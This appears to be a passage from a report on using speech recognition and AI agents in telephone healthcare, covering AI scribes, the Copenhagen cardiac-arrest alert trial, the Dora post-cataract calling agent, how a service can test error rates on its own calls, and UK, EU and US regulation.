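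These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) drew on 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. It says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes, and one patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. The August warning concerned scribes used in consulting rooms, so it is weak evidence about telephone calls.

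Better audio would not prevent every such error. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Fox, Markham and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and one scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A perfect transcript would have contained both remarks, and the software would still have had to identify the clinician's final choice.

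The clinician's review is therefore the main safeguard, although doctors checking their own dictated notes left about half of the significant errors uncorrected. In a phone consultation, the clinician at least heard the patient over the same line and could ask about anything unclear.

### Live support: the Copenhagen trial

The best evidence on live support comes from Copenhagen's ambulance service, which used software to detect cardiac arrest during emergency calls. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a neural network transcribed the call, and a second program used the text to predict whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. The second program updated its prediction every second and could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen once the estimated probability passed a threshold.

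In a 2019 study of past calls, the software detected 84.1 per cent of cardiac arrests, with a specificity of 97.3 per cent. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reported its performance on 169,049 live calls, 1,110 of which involved confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
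| Arrests detected (sensitivity) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out (specificity) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

On real telephone calls, the software detected more arrests. The trial reports no word error rate, so it doesn't show how accurate the transcripts were. Detecting a cardiac arrest may require recognizing only a few key phrases, which is easier than recording a drug and its dose.

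The trial tested whether the alerts helped. Each time the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see the alert or not. The main comparison covered the 654 calls that involved real arrests and met the other conditions, such as that CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths) had not started before the call.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
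| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with alerts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.6 points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. One table in the paper gives 93.7 per cent for the alert group, but 296 out of 318 is 93.1 per cent. The reported P value of 0.15 also seems slightly too low, since these counts give about 0.23, but neither value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

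### Why good detection made so little difference

The alerts could not have improved recognition much. The trial compared only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests in those calls. Even if every dispatcher had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference that Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect. The alerts could not help with arrests that the software missed.

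Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to show one, 2,122 (82%) were not confirmed arrests. The software did not display the basis for its predictions, so dispatchers could not check whether an alert came from something the caller had said or from a transcription error. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 real arrests despite an alert. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given dispatchers more training, but the trial did not test which of these problems mattered most.

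The alerts also did not speed up recognition much. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared in calls where alerts were hidden. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so seeing alerts in some calls may have made them better at recognising arrests in the others, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were.

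Following every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests, 22 in the alert group and 32 in the other, but it would also have sent 1,519 extra ambulances at top priority, an increase of 2.7 per cent in the total. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which might be worthwhile in a city with spare ambulances but dangerous in one without.

The service also has to keep working when the software fails. During the trial, overloaded servers left a quarter of the calls unprocessed. A dispatcher who relies on alerts might take the absence of one as reassurance when the system is down.

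Later research has extended automatic detection to other emergencies. The 2026 study of the Hangzhou crisis line, for example, looked for suicide risk in transcripts of recorded calls. But like the 2019 Copenhagen study, it measured detection, not whether staff made better decisions. Before relying on such a system, an ambulance service should test again whether it improves staff decisions, with fewer false alerts and better training.

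### Agents that act on what they hear

Ufonia's agent Dora phones patients after cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters (drifting specks in the vision). It then recommends whether a clinician should review the patient. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a Dutch version on 105 patients with an average age of 72. Ufonia staff co-wrote the paper.

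The software translates each answer into English and sorts it into a category such as "red eye", with a confidence score. If the score is too low, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice. If information is still missing, or the patient asks something Dora can't answer, it recommends a review.

The patients also received their usual care, so nobody depended on Dora alone. The table compares Dora's recommendations with three kinds of clinical judgement. The British figures come from an earlier study by Meinert and colleagues, as summarised by Wanten's team. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from published percentages.

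| Compared with | Cases needing review that Dora flagged | Other cases that Dora cleared |
|---|---|---|
| UK, specialist reviewing the same call | 60 of 64 | 113 of 131 |
| Netherlands, week 1, clinician listening to the same call | 44 of 44 | 44 of 56 |
| Netherlands, week 4, clinician listening to the same call | 29 of 31 | 52 of 67 |
| Netherlands, week 1, separate phone consultation | 1 of 1 | 36 of 86 |

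The Dutch study's headline result, a sensitivity of 100 per cent with no missed concerns, comes from the last row and is based on one patient. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 20.7 to 100 per cent, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how often Dora would miss a problem. The other rows are more informative, and in two of them Dora cleared a few cases that a clinician would have reviewed.

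Dora also flagged 50 patients for whom the separate consultation found no concern. Speech recognition probably caused only a minority of these false alarms, since clinicians who listened to the 100 week-1 calls flagged 44 patients, compared with Dora's 56. Most of the false alarms seem to come from what the calls covered and how cautiously both Dora and the listening clinicians judged the answers.

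Repeating a question can fail as a safeguard. Two of the six patients with new floaters mentioned them, but Dora did not register the answer. It asked again, as designed, and both patients then said no. New floaters can be a sign of a torn retina, so a safer rule would be to send the call to a clinician whenever Dora has to repeat a question about a warning symptom, though this would add false alarms. In this study, the error did not lead Dora to clear anyone whom the listening clinician would have flagged at week 1.

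A phone call cannot detect some problems. At the four-week hospital visit, four patients whom Dora had cleared needed an unexpected change in care. Three of them had no symptoms, and doctors found their problems only by examining the eye. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace routine phone consultations but not the final examination.

The results may also overstate how well the system works for the patients who are hardest to transcribe. The study excluded people who did not speak Dutch or had significant hearing or cognitive problems. Of 168 suitable patients, 57 did not take part, and some of those who declined expected to have difficulty with the call. A service that phones everyone would also reach such people and should offer them a human caller.

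### Recording the call well

Before it chooses any software, a service can often improve the audio by asking its telephone supplier to keep wideband calls wideband all the way to the recogniser, instead of passing them through a narrowband switchboard. The gain will probably be modest, since halving the sampling rate added only about 3 points to the error rate in the best controlled experiment. Calls from traditional landlines can't benefit.

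Recording the caller and the staff member on separate channels may help more. It keeps their voices apart when they talk over each other, removes most doubt about who said "no", and lets the service measure errors in the patient's speech alone. But it also leaves long silences on each channel, which can lead a recogniser to output words that nobody said. The software should therefore skip these silences without cutting off the first word after them.

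NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests asking suppliers whether their products reduce background noise or filter out unwanted frequencies to make speech clearer. A service should also ask whether it can turn this processing off, because noise reduction can make transcripts worse.

### A test on the service's own calls

Published error rates vary too much to predict how a product will do on a particular service's calls. A service can find out for itself in five steps:

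1. Draw a random sample of real calls, with permission to use them. Then add extra calls from groups that are rare in the sample. For each call, note the type of line, the language and accent, the patient's age and any speech difficulty.
2. Have people transcribe the original audio without seeing the machine's version.
3. Ask two clinicians to grade every difference by its clinical impact, as in the study by Ellis and colleagues. The scale should treat a wrong address or dosing interval as serious where it could cause harm.
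4. Run the whole process, including read-back and review, and count the serious errors that remain in the signed note or in the action taken.
5. Grade a sample of the service's current notes or calls in the same way, so that there is something to compare the result with.

The service should choose the pass mark before it sees any results. The extra calls should include some with a relative or an interpreter. Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, warns that errors are more likely when several people are present, the medical history is complex or the patient speaks limited English (reported in Guillaud, 2026, *La transcription automatique en ses limites*).

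A clean result can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the test finds no serious error in 300 independent calls. If the true rate of calls with a serious error is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

**If a test finds no serious errors in 300 calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.** At that rate, a service that passed the test and handles 50,000 calls a year would make about 500 serious errors a year. Dividing 3 by the number of calls tested gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

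| Calls tested with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 300 calls also can't establish safety for each group of patients. If they include only 50 from people with a strong regional accent, the upper limit for that group is 5.8 per cent. The extra calls from rare groups help, but they should count towards the overall rate only if the service weights them to match its normal mix of callers.

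The calculation assumes that the calls are independent and that the graders find every serious error. Calls from the same patient are likely to go wrong in the same way, so they provide less evidence than the same number of calls from different patients. If graders miss one serious error in five, the upper limit for 300 calls rises from 1.0 to about 1.2 per cent.

A random sample is also a poor test of whether an agent catches rare emergencies. In the Dutch study, only 1 of 87 patients had a concern that the phone consultation picked up. A service should add recordings of calls from patients who turned out to have a serious problem. Even if the software flags all 30 such calls in a test, it could still miss nearly 1 in 10 in practice. Old recordings are not enough to test an agent that chooses its own questions, so the service will need a trial period in which staff also phone every patient.

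A service that uses the software for live support also has to compare what call handlers do with and without it, because accurate alerts may have no effect on their actions, as was found in Copenhagen.

### UK rules

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which software counts as a medical device in Great Britain. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), this depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do.

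| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter, or suggests codes for conditions named in the conversation, for review | No |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Summarises only, but is sold as improving diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves transcripts and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The guidance doesn't cover agents that phone patients or software that listens to emergency calls. By the same reasoning, both would probably be medical devices if they are intended to monitor patients or detect illness. Devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product if its advertising implies otherwise.

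This is looser than the earlier position. In June 2025, NHS England required any product that summarises consultations to have at least the lowest class of medical device status, according to SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex.

NHS England now leaves much of the checking to local organisations. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving any output before relying on it for care. In the same letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to secure contracts that let them audit the product throughout its use, including when the supplier updates the AI model. A service could use that right to repeat its acceptance test. Under the separate guidance on scribes, organisations should monitor accuracy independently of the manufacturer and confirm that the product works for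 patients with different accents. NHS England keeps a register of self-certified suppliers but does not endorse them.

Doctors' organisations have objected to the guidance. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) warns that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and trusts, and that similar products could face different rules because companies market them differently. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that critics also think it wrong to rely on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The law firm Mills & Reeve, by contrast, thinks the guidance brings much-needed clarity.

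### EU and US rules

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending ambulances, or triages emergency patients. The Copenhagen software would probably count as high-risk. A tool that only displays the caller's words is harder to classify, because the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task.

These duties include risk management and registration (RAPS, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*), but they don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, which can include medical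 devices (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

The European Commission consulted until 23 July 2026 on draft guidelines for what counts as high-risk AI (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (European Commission, 2026) gives the example of software that transcribes and summarises conversations with people applying for public benefits. The high-risk duties don't apply to this software if the official is present during the conversation and can check the summary. The same reasoning would favour live transcription for an emergency call handler over an agent that takes the call alone, though the example isn't about emergency calls.

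In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some administrative software from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An alert that gives no reasons, like Copenhagen's, would probably not meet that condition. The exclusion for professional advice doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on these exclusions changes more often than the law, so a service should check the current version.

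None of these rules sets a standard for telephone audio. The MHRA's guidance doesn't mention it, and NHS England's covers only whether a product can be integrated with telephony. The AI Act regulates what software does with an emergency call but not the quality of the audio it receives. A product can therefore comply with the rules on scribes without being tested on a narrowband line.

### Whether to deploy now or wait

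The case for deployment is strongest where staff can't keep up with demand. Dora's Dutch results suggest that about four in ten patients could go without a clinician's call a week after surgery, and Wanten and colleagues cite average staff cost savings of $47.78 per patient in Britain. In *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, the plan for the British study, automated calls were expected to spare patients a trip to hospital and free clinicians to treat others sooner.

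Scribes may also save time. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* reports NHS England's estimate that they save up to two or three minutes per consultation. Healthwatch England cites a study of nine London services in which scribes shortened appointments and let services see more patients. But careful review could take up much of the time saved, since clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. A service should measure the total time, including review.

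The case for delay is that patients suffer the consequences of errors that nobody has counted. Some patients may also say less if they know that software is transcribing the conversation. In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, 48 per cent were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28 per cent when discussing mental health and 23 per cent when discussing domestic abuse. Overall, 38 per cent supported the NHS rollout and 37 per cent opposed it. Sixty-nine per cent would be more comfortable if the clinician committed to checking the scribe's work.

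Delaying use of the software also carries risks, because patients already go without timely follow-up and clinicians already make mistakes in their notes. A service that has passed its own test and gives staff time to review the drafts has good reason to start using the software for draft notes. Callers should know that the software is in use and be able to refuse it. Live alerts should first run with the output hidden from staff, so that the service can count false alerts.

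An agent should start with routine calls where a delay of a day or two would do little harm, and staff should phone every patient whose assessment is uncertain. It is much harder to justify letting an agent decide alone that a caller with chest pain or suicidal thoughts needs no human attention. The Dora results come from selected patients after a low-risk operation, and even among them the agent cleared a few people whom a clinician would have reviewed.
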